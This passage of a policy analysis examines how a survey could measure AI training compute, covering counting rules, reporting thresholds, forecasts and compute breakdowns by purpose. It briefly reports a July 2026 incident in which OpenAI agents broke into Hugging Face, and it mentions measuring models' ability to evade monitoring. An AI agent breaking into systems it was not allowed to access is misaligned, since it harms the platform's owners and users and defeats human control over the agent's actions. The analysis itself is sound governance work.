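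Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how complicated counting can get. According to Erben and colleagues, the institute collected answers from its own model and a pool of outside models, had a strong model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o grade them, and trained on pairs of better and worse answers. To count all the compute involved, the institute would need to know how much GPT-4o uses to grade an answer, which OpenAI does not publish. Erben and colleagues would count an operation only if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Most of the answers and grades fail that test because another developer could reuse them. The test is easy to apply to Tülu, but it would exclude most of the invented company's synthetic data, however much the company spent on it.

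The European Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. This reason is convincing for text that a company collects from the web, but a company could publish its own dataset and subtract 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from its total. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but their six-month exception for a developer's own releases makes this harder.

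An exemption for open resources has a much bigger effect if it covers model weights, because a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model would then leave out the computation used to train the base model, which the Commission counts.

### Teacher models

The older model in the project is also a teacher, since the new model learns from its output. Training the older model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. In the EU's consultation, FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, asked whether a small model's total should include its teacher's training, and cited Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a model that exists specifically to teach smaller ones. The Commission finally decided not to count the teacher's training, but it does count the computation the teacher uses to generate private data.

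Casper and colleagues would count the teacher model because they want to include everything upstream of the final system. The argument is strongest when a company builds a teacher solely to produce one small model. If only the small model's training counts, the company can shift most of the computation into the teacher and report very little of it.

The case for counting the teacher's training compute is weaker when the teacher has many students. If the invented company distilled five models from the same teacher and counted the teacher's training each time, the five reports would together include 2 × 10^26 FLOP for training that took 4 × 10^25. Inherited base runs cause the same double counting. Also, a developer that distills a competitor's model usually cannot find out how much compute that model's training took.

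### Discarded branches and recomputation

The hypothetical company also trained a branch of its model with 1 × 10^25 FLOP and then dropped it. The Frontier Model Forum excludes such branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It excludes recomputation because the extra operations only save memory and do not make the model more capable. The argument about recomputation is good if the total is meant to indicate capability, because two companies could train identical models and only the one whose chips had little memory would have to recompute.

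Casper and colleagues call both exclusions a loophole. The recomputation exclusion seems a modest concern, since a full extra forward pass adds at most a third to the total from the model formula. However, outsiders would find it hard to check how many operations a company had labelled as repeats.

Discarded branches are a more serious problem. Suppose a company trains five branches with 10^25 FLOP each and releases the best. Choosing among five is part of why the model is good, but the Forum's rule counts only one of them.

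The European Commission does not mention discarded branches, and a company could defend either counting or excluding them. The Commission exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it, such as exploratory research and failed data experiments, and a discarded branch fits that description. But picking the best of five branches closely resembles picking the best ten of 100 samples, and in that case the Commission counts the compute used to generate the rejected samples.

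### Safety work and permitted estimates

The European Commission does not count evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because they only diagnose the model. It counts safety training because that updates the parameters. Casper and colleagues exempt work done solely for safety, so that developers have no reason to cut it to stay under a threshold. If a tenth of the invented project's reinforcement learning only taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, they would deduct 0.2 × 10^25 from the project's total.

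That concern matters for a law that imposes duties above a threshold, but much less for a confidential survey, where crossing the threshold means filling in a form. A survey probably doesn't need the exemption, which would also require a difficult judgement because the same training often makes a model both safer and more useful.

The rules on estimates have a larger effect. The European Commission's draft allowed approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The final text allows an overall error of up to 30% of the reported figure, if the company believes its estimate is that accurate and documents its assumptions. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to get, for example when a company must estimate before training is complete. Such a wide margin is less necessary in a survey of finished runs.

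Erben and colleagues tolerate errors of this size because regulatory thresholds are set in powers of ten, so even doubling a total seldom changes much. They chose their 20% limit for untracked components partly because it is close to the error that remains after averaging the two methods. This is reasonable for a regulator sorting models into two groups, but a survey that publishes sums or growth rates needs more accurate figures, since its readers may take a 20% change to be real.

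### One project, several totals

The table shows what the invented company would report under each rulebook, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Item | Compute used | Frontier Model Forum, narrow reading | European Commission, final text | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
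| Teacher's training | 4 | – | – | 4 |
| Discarded branch | 1 | – | – | 0 or 1 |
| Recomputation | 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 9.5 | 14 or 15 |

The Forum's figure is 8 × 10^25 only if a company assumes it can leave out the computation for data and teachers, which the Forum does not mention. A company that assumed it had to include both would report 1.35 × 10^26.

On the most natural reading, the Commission's total is 9.5 × 10^25, not the same 1.35 × 10^26. Casper and colleagues described the Commission's draft as counting teacher models, but the final text expressly exempts the training of those models. If the company had chosen its final model from competing branches and treated the rejected branch like a rejected sample, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26.

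It is also unclear whether Casper and colleagues would count the branch. It contributed neither weights nor data, so it is not clearly upstream of the final system, and excluding it would make the total 1.4 × 10^26. But they object to excluding discarded branches, which points to 1.5 × 10^26.

The permitted 30% error is almost as large as these disagreements. If the correct total under the Commission's rules is 9.5 × 10^25, a company could report anything from about 7.3 × 10^25 to 1.36 × 10^26, and the correct total would still be within 30% of the reported figure. Both the Forum's narrow total and the one with data and teacher added fall inside that range.

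Even the 1.5 × 10^26 figure omits some of the computation the company used for research. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of R&D compute spending at all three companies it examined.

A survey could ask for the six items separately instead of choosing between the rulebooks, and the collecting body could then calculate any of these totals. This is close to the itemised reporting that Casper and colleagues recommend. But the split between pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data would reveal part of how a company trains its models. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that, of the companies making reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. Some developers that would give a total in confidence might refuse to give the split.

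A shorter form would probably be better. Its main figure would cover pre-training and reinforcement learning, including every attempt the model generated, since only these items count under all three rulebooks. A second line would cover compute for private synthetic data, with estimates allowed. On a third, the developer would report the training compute of its own teacher model, which the collecting body would leave out of its totals. Without this line, the collecting body would not learn that the hypothetical teacher existed, because its 4 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below a reporting threshold of 10^26. A single yes-or-no question could ask whether recomputation and discarded branches together exceeded a fifth of the main figure. In this project they come to just under 19%, so the company would answer no.

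## Where to set the size threshold

A low reporting threshold covers more of the industry's compute but requires more forms, many of them from small developers with no staff to spare for statistics. But coverage and burden rise at different rates, because a few very large runs use most of the compute.

Suppose developers in one country finish twelve training runs in a year. In units of 10^25 FLOP, the runs used 50, 30, 20, 9, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.8 and 0.5, for a total of 1.34 × 10^27 FLOP.

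| Developers report every run of at least | Runs reported | Share of runs | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 25% | 74% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 50% | 92% |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 8 | 67% | 97% |
| 10^25 | 10 | 83% | 99% |
| 10^23 | 12 | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP requires seven more forms and adds a quarter of the country's training compute. Lowering it again to 10^23 requires two more forms and adds only 1%, and a real country would probably have many more small runs than this example. The tenth run used exactly 10^25 FLOP, so it would be excluded if the threshold were worded as "greater than" 10^25, as in the EU's AI Act, instead of "at least" 10^25.

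### Why a survey can go lower than a law

A survey can set a lower size threshold than a law, and so include many more runs that turn out to be unimportant. Lawmakers have good reason to set their thresholds high. A developer that crosses the threshold in California's SB 53 has to publish transparency reports and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and a start-up that crosses it by accident may need lawyers. Developers covered by a survey only fill in a form, so including an unimportant run wastes a few hours of someone's time.

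A survey that covers only training runs above the legal threshold also can't help anyone decide whether that threshold is right. The California legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text). To judge when that legislation is needed, officials would need to know how many such models there are and how fast they are growing.

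### Where the existing lines came from

The 10^26 line began as a reporting threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to the order.

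When the order came out, its threshold was well above the compute used in any known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold.

The EU has two lower thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, although the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, about 17 trillion tokens by the 6 × P × D formula.

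SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) explains that a developer that has trained a frontier model becomes a "large frontier developer", with extra duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill set this figure at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California State Assembly. Legislators raised it to $500 million in response to opposition.

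### How many models will cross these lines

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started from 296 models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, all released between 2017 and 2023.

They first projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a detailed analysis of chip supply and use, and 6.3-fold, the historical growth in training compute. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight, a choice they acknowledge is subjective. They then assumed that 40% of total AI compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes.

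For that step they used a pattern that is also handy for designing a survey. In every year they examined, the compute spent on models up to a given size followed roughly the same curve:

share of training compute in models up to size m = (m / M)^k

M is the size of the year's largest run, and k has ranged from about 0.9 to 1.1. If k is 1, a survey with a threshold of T covers 1 − T/M of the compute, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run covers 90% and one at a hundredth covers 99%. In the twelve-run example, where the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the formula predicts 80% coverage at 10^26 and 98% at 10^25. The actual figures were 74% and 99%. Survey designers who know the approximate size of the largest run can therefore roughly estimate coverage before they send out any forms.

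| Released models worldwide | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, estimate | about 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| End of 2028, 90% interval | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning also expect each year to add more models above these lines than the year before.

These forecasts may be too low, because the database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or cost more than $1 million to train, and so misses many smaller ones. The forecasts also cover only released models, while a survey should include internal and abandoned runs. But the forecasts could also be too high. Final training runs have been a small share of R&D compute at the companies Epoch AI examined, and if developers are putting a growing share of their compute into experiments and serving customers, fewer runs will cross the thresholds than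 Kumar and Manning expect.

Even so, one office could read every form submitted to a national survey with a threshold of 10^25. Going from 30 models to 165 in under four years means an average of fewer than 40 new models a year worldwide, or about 75 at the top of the interval, and the survey would receive forms for only some of these.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models need. The report also says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less.

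Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the reason in an essay published the same day, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, so a model's total training compute now indicates rather little about what it can do. He was mainly answering a proposal from OpenAI to limit models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how well they predict text. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also forecast that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research.

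Anthropic had already asked for a lower threshold. When it supported SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it can't see their figures. McCandlish also said that regulation had not covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because it relied on 10^26 alone.

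The disclosure was vague in a way that matters to a statistician, because "most" allows for the biggest models to be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), argues that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, having used more than 10^26. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* records that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had speculated before the disclosure that Mythos took around 10^27. That estimate is also consistent with what McCandlish said.

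The counting rule is also only partly known. backslashN reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether they also include private synthetic data or the training of teacher models, which could determine whether a model falls above or below the threshold. The invented project in the previous section came to 8 × 10^25 FLOP under one set of counting rules and as much as 1.5 × 10^26 under another.

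Even this vague statement gave outsiders better information than they had. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10^26 operations, and lowered the guess after reading the statement. An earlier comment from Anthropic had also suggested lower figures. In a note posted in March 2025, Willison (2025) reported Anthropic as saying that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Those later models may well have been much bigger with most of them still below 10^26 FLOP.

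A survey with a fixed threshold of 10^26 can miss much of a leading developer's work. Suppose one company made the example's runs of 9, 8 and 6 × 10^25, and one of those runs produced the best model in the country. The company would have nothing to report. The survey could also mislead people about trends. If developers learned to build better models with smaller runs, the number of runs above 10^26 would fall, and readers might take this for a slowdown.

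Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP fixes the problem for a while. Nesov guesses that improvements that became available during 2026 cut the compute a model needs by about a factor of three. If developers repeated that every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about two years.

### Why compute is still a good first filter

Despite these problems, compute is still useful for deciding which companies to survey. Anthropic's own solution is to lower the compute threshold, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company that trains nothing above 10^25 FLOP may one day matter a great deal, but for now it is reasonable to survey it last.

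Compute also has practical advantages over the alternatives. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before a run starts, and can calculate the total even for a run that it abandons or never tests. The figure doesn't depend on which benchmarks are popular. Companies that offer models in Europe already have to know whether those models exceed 10^25 FLOP, so a survey that uses the same threshold requires little new work from them.

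Experts disagree about what role compute thresholds should play. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to say how far they agreed with 98 statements, and 166 took part. The researchers, from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, drew most of the sample from the OECD's network of AI policy experts. Some participants liked compute thresholds because compute is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. Others objected that developers can game the thresholds and that they can quickly become ineffective. Anthropic's disclosure seems to support that prediction.

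Participants widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk. Judging that risk is much harder than deciding who gets a questionnaire, so the result is not an argument against using a compute threshold for a survey. Schuett and colleagues also warn that asking so many questions about thresholds may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable.

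*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations influenced SB 53, also concluded that training compute alone was not the best way to decide which companies to regulate, partly because the compute that AI needs keeps changing. The final version took a harder line on this question than the draft, according to the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. The report's conclusion is a good reason to add a second test to a survey, and the possible tests differ a lot in what they would catch.

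### A line that moves with the largest run

The survey could ask for every run within a factor of ten of the largest one to date, instead of using a fixed number. Kumar and Manning find that this threshold would capture a fairly steady number of models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028 and a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The reporting burden would stay predictable, and nobody would have to update the threshold by hand. In the example, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and would cover six runs that account for 92% of the compute.

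But one company's very large run can push other companies' runs out of scope. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pre-training run, planned for January 2027, might take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If a developer in the example added a run of that size, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26. Only four of the thirteen runs would then be in scope, and the survey would again leave out the company with three runs just under 10^26. The threshold rises with the largest run even though good models can be getting smaller, so it moves in the wrong direction to address the problem that Anthropic described.

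Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run is also bad for secrecy. Respondents have to know the threshold, and anyone who knows how it was set can multiply by ten to get the size of the largest run. The collecting body could base the threshold on a public estimate of that run instead, but outsiders' estimates are often poor.

### Tests of the company's size

A spending or revenue test applies to the developer instead of the run. Accountants already produce the figures, and a company can't avoid the test by splitting a run into pieces or training more efficiently.

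Revenue is the weaker of the two, because a laboratory can spend billions on training before it sells anything. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal rules avoids this problem by accepting either measure. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. A proposed Californian ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has more tests, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 employees working on AI. A survey doesn't need so many tests, since each one adds a definition that respondents could dispute.

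The cost of a single run is a poor proxy for total spending. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have fallen well short of that.

Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that pass both a compute test and a money test, and SB 53 reserves its extra duties for such companies. This makes sense in a law because it spares small companies the heaviest duties. A survey should instead cover companies that pass either test. Every company would report its runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research would report its largest run even if it had none above that size. The survey would then still cover the leading laboratories if frontier training ever fell below 10^25 FLOP.

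### Tests of what the model can do

Governments mostly care about capability, so a test score seems a natural threshold for requesting a form. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* describes Kaplan's proposal to track several such measures, including general benchmarks, a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also argues that general capability scores are fairly hard to game. A developer that wanted a low score would have to make its product worse and lose customers, or lie and risk being caught by an auditor.

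Capability scores can be too imprecise for a survey's reporting threshold. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But as 机器之心 points out, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public. If the threshold were 177, Anthropic would have to report Opus 5.5 and OpenAI would not have to report Astra, and the different test conditions might be the only reason.

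A capability test also can't cover a run that the developer abandons before testing the model, and it makes companies do the expensive part, evaluating the model, before they know whether they need to report it. It would work better as a backstop. If a model from a developer below every other threshold ranked near the top of the public rankings, the collecting body could write to the company and ask about it. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models is a legal version of the same idea.

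### A short form below the line

The survey could use two forms, depending on the size of the run. The long form, for large runs, would have separate lines for synthetic data and teacher models and a list of the runs that the reported run descends from. The short form, for smaller runs, would ask for the total, the completion date and the starting weights.

Suppose the long form takes 40 hours of staff time and the short form takes four. Suppose also that the company with the runs of 9, 8 and 6 × 10^25 spends $3 billion a year on AI research, as do the makers of the three larger runs, and that the other companies are small. The options compare as follows for the twelve runs in the example.

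| Design | Staff hours | Compute covered in total | Compute covered in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long form from 10^26, nothing below | 120 | 74% | 74% |
| Long form from 10^25 | 400 | 99% | 99% |
| Long form from 10^26, short form from 10^25 | 148 | 99% | 74% |
| Long form from 10^26 or for big spenders, short form for other runs from 10^25 | 256 | 99% | 92% |

The third design covers almost all the compute for only 28 extra hours, all on short forms. The fourth adds another 108 hours at a company that builds leading models with runs below 10^26, where the extra reporting is most useful. After Anthropic's disclosure, the fourth is probably the best of the four designs. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were unsure how many tiers of thresholds there should be, and several thought it depended on the context. Two seem enough for a survey, since a third would save few hours.

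### Runs that stop just short

When a rule starts to apply at a certain size, firms have a reason to stay just below that size. Economists call the resulting clustering below the threshold *bunching*. There is no public evidence of bunching in AI training, though little could exist while developers keep their compute figures secret.

Developers have more incentive to stay below a compute threshold when the legal duties attached to it are heavier. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November 2026, set out recommendations for mandatory outside testing, emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI that designs its own successors. If California attached duties like these to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP might well decide that 9.9 × 10^25 was enough. A survey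 that used the same threshold would then stop covering the run just as the developer changed its plans.

A survey that starts at 10^25 could detect this. If k is about 1 in Kumar and Manning's formula, each doubling in size should contain about the same number of runs. The collecting body can compare the number of runs between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 with the number between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. In the example, there are three in the first band and one in the second. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance, so the body would have to pool several years of answers before accusing anyone.

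Showing that a company is dodging the threshold would also require ruling out innocent explanations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the company attributes this to efficiency. It has also been lobbying for a threshold ten times lower, which a company dodging the current one would be unlikely to do.

The survey's own threshold should cause less bunching. A developer whose run grows from 9.9 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP only has to fill in a short form that takes four hours, and few companies would redesign a training run to avoid that. Measurement error is likely to matter more. Developers can easily misestimate a run's compute by 10% or 20%, so the instructions should tell them to report any run whose plausible range reaches the threshold.

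### Changing the line later

Any threshold chosen in 2026 will need revising, and legislatures are slow. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust its definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the California State Assembly. The final law instead provides for a yearly review of the definitions, but the legislature must still act to change them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold, kept the original definition if the agency did nothing, and adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year (AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). The EU can raise or lower its threshold without a new law.

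The body that runs a voluntary survey faces the opposite danger, because it can change its form whenever it likes and make its counts hard to compare over time. If it lowered the threshold in the example from 10^26 to 10^25, the number of reported runs would jump from three to ten even though the industry had not changed. It should give developers a year's notice of any change and keep publishing the number of runs above the old threshold alongside the new count.

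It makes sense to start with a low threshold, because a survey that starts at 10^26 FLOP can never recover the smaller runs from its early years. A survey that starts at 10^25 can still report how many runs exceeded 10^26. The threshold should rise only when the smallest runs are no longer informative, for example when runs below 2 × 10^25 FLOP have made up more than half of the forms and less than 1% of the compute for two years running. It is easier to tell when the threshold should be lowered. If a company that qualifies only by its spending reports that its best model took less than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is already too high.

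## Surveying all compute use instead of single runs

A survey can avoid most of these threshold problems by asking about all of a developer's compute use instead of its individual runs. Each quarter, the developer would report how much compute it used in total, including runs of every size, and how much went to each purpose, such as training, experiments and serving customers.

Several of the earlier disputes then matter much less. The developer doesn't have to decide where one run ends and the next begins, or whether a discarded branch belongs to the finished model. The hypothetical project whose total depended on the counting rules would count once, in full, as 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of R&D. Developers would gain nothing by splitting a run or stopping just short of a threshold.

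The collecting body can also check whether a developer's reported hours add up. A developer with 100,000 chips from July to September has about 221 million chip-hours to account for, so the hours it reports for all purposes, plus idle time, must add up to that total. If it omits a project, the total will fall short unless it reports those hours under another heading. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

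The main drawback of surveying total compute is the loss of information about individual models. A company that reports 3 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training in a quarter may have done one very large run or ten smaller ones. One more question, about the largest run, would recover most of the important information. The survey would still need a rule for which companies to ask, and one based on research spending would be enough.

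### How much research compute goes into final runs

The best evidence for surveying all compute use is an Epoch AI analysis from March 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Source of the spending figure | Share for final runs |
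|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | Epoch AI's earlier estimate | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Stock market listing documents | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Stock market listing documents | 12.3% |

The spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, is public because they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The cost of their final training runs is not public, so Denain and Wu estimated it. They took the models released over a period similar to the one covered by the spending data but starting one quarter later, since companies pay for a model's development some months before its release. For each model, they divided the training FLOP by the speed the chips reach in practice to get chip-hours, then multiplied by an hourly price.

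Denain and Wu ran 50,000 random combinations of inputs to see how much their results could vary. For most of the training, they assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $12 million at 35% of peak speed and $1.50 an hour, and about $56 million at 15% and $3.00. For reinforcement learning, their article gives a range of 5% to 20% of peak speed in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, and it isn't clear which range the results use.

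The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain. About 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share for final runs falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is too low, because MiniMax's R&D spending still includes the cost of developing Hailuo. The Z.ai figure may be too high, because the spending estimate covers only computing services bought from other companies and leaves out hardware that Z.ai owns or leases.

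These percentages are also shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs. If OpenAI's other research had been half as efficient as its final runs, those runs would have made up about 18% of its R&D operations. They would have been a majority only if they were more than nine times as efficient as the other research, which seems very unlikely. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the finding that final runs took a minority of the compute is fairly safe for these three companies.

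A survey of only final runs would therefore have missed 77% to 90% of the R&D compute spending at these companies. It could also miss growth in that spending. If a developer doubled its research budget from $5 billion to $10 billion and spent all the new money on experiments, its final runs would look the same as the year before. Including abandoned runs and synthetic data, as the run-based forms in the previous sections do, would capture some of the missing spending, but many experiments are probably too small to reach any sensible threshold.

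Final training runs are an even smaller share of a company's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. If final runs still used about a tenth of the R&D compute, they used about a twentieth of the total.

The missing experiments matter because developers use them to find better methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) responds to a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute to test their ideas. In a model Tadepalli borrows from Ryan Greenblatt, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, so doubling R&D compute alone speeds up progress by 37%. Accounting for the extra compute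 in this model brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Quarterly figures for R&D compute would help settle this disagreement, but figures for final training runs would help very little.

### Deciding what the total includes

A survey of all compute also needs a rule for which chips each company reports. As with single runs, the company that uses rented chips should report them. For example, xAI agreed in 2026 to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, so Anthropic would report what those chips do. The outside estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also assign rented chips to the company that uses them.

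Compute for models hosted by another company is harder to account for. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, on chips that OpenAI doesn't control, although OpenAI gets part of the revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), counting these chips might raise OpenAI's total compute by around 25%, and by 50% at most. If a developer uses 50 units of compute for R&D and 50 to serve its own customers, its R&D share is 50%. Counting another 25 units of hosted serving would lower that share to 40%, even though its R&D compute hasn't changed.

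Google raises the opposite problem, because its AI laboratory shares chips with the rest of the company. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and serves Google's Gemini models to businesses. Other chips run models that recommend videos and rank adverts. Google could measure this split much better than Epoch AI can, but it would still have to decide whether a recommendation model counts as frontier AI.

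A sensible survey would make R&D compute its main total and report serving separately, with hosted serving on its own line. Who hosts the finished model would then not affect the split of R&D between purposes. The form should also say that a laboratory inside a larger group reports its own research and leaves out recommendation systems and chips rented to outsiders.

### Dividing compute by purpose

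Chan and colleagues propose tracking how a company distributes its compute as one of 14 measures of how far AI is automating AI research. They would break down the company's FLOP into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference (running the company's own coding and research agents) and external deployment (serving customers). If internal inference grows faster than external deployment, AI is probably doing more of the research. Comparing the two helps to distinguish automation from the company's ordinary growth.

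They rate the feasibility as "moderate to high". Companies already track their compute closely to manage costs, and a large pre-training run needs months of planning and its own reserved hardware. Sorting the remaining compute use is harder. They suggest that one automatic classifier could label the jobs researchers submit to a cluster, and another could label the logs of internal agents.

Chan and colleagues also warn that the split can change for reasons unrelated to automation. A company that halves the compute it needs for each customer's answer will appear to have shifted towards research, even if its customers and researchers do the same things as before. Companies can also move compute between research and products in response to investors' demands. And because companies organise their research differently, the same category may mean different things at different companies.

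Some of the categories also overlap. Suppose an AI agent designs and runs 200 small experiments overnight. The agent's own computation counts as internal inference and the experiments count as experimentation, but a company that labels whole projects might put everything under one or the other. A survey needs a rule for such cases, and the simplest is to classify each job separately and record which agent started it.

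Chan and colleagues rate this metric's sensitivity as high, because the figures show both a company's resources and how productively it uses them. A competitor would learn far more from seven categories reported every quarter than from the size of one finished run. A first survey might cover only training, experiments, internal inference and serving.

### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic has published a small part of such a breakdown. In September 2026 it released three measurements of its own research, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents as a way to give the public a view into frontier labs. One was the share of compute that goes to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) and evaluations. According to Infobae, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for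 AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. For research that AI agents carried out, the share was about 12%.

If 12% of the agents' compute went to safety work and only 6% of all R&D compute did, the agents can't have used more than about half of the total. If they used a quarter, about 4% of the remaining compute went to safety. Anyone running a survey that promises to keep some figures secret should check whether two related shares would reveal them before publishing both.

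A single week may not represent the whole year. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute a week for safety research. If a large training run brings total R&D compute to 100 units one week, the safety share is 6%. If the total is only 60 units in a week without such a run, the share is 10%, even though the safety researchers did the same amount of work. Measuring over a full quarter would smooth out much of this variation. Anthropic intends to publish its measures regularly, which will help as long as it doesn't pick weeks with favorable results.

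A share also doesn't show how much compute is used. A laboratory that puts 6% of its 600,000 chips into safety research uses 36,000 chips for it, while one that puts in 20% of 50,000 uses 10,000. Compute is a rough measure of effort anyway, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Anthropic itself makes this point, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

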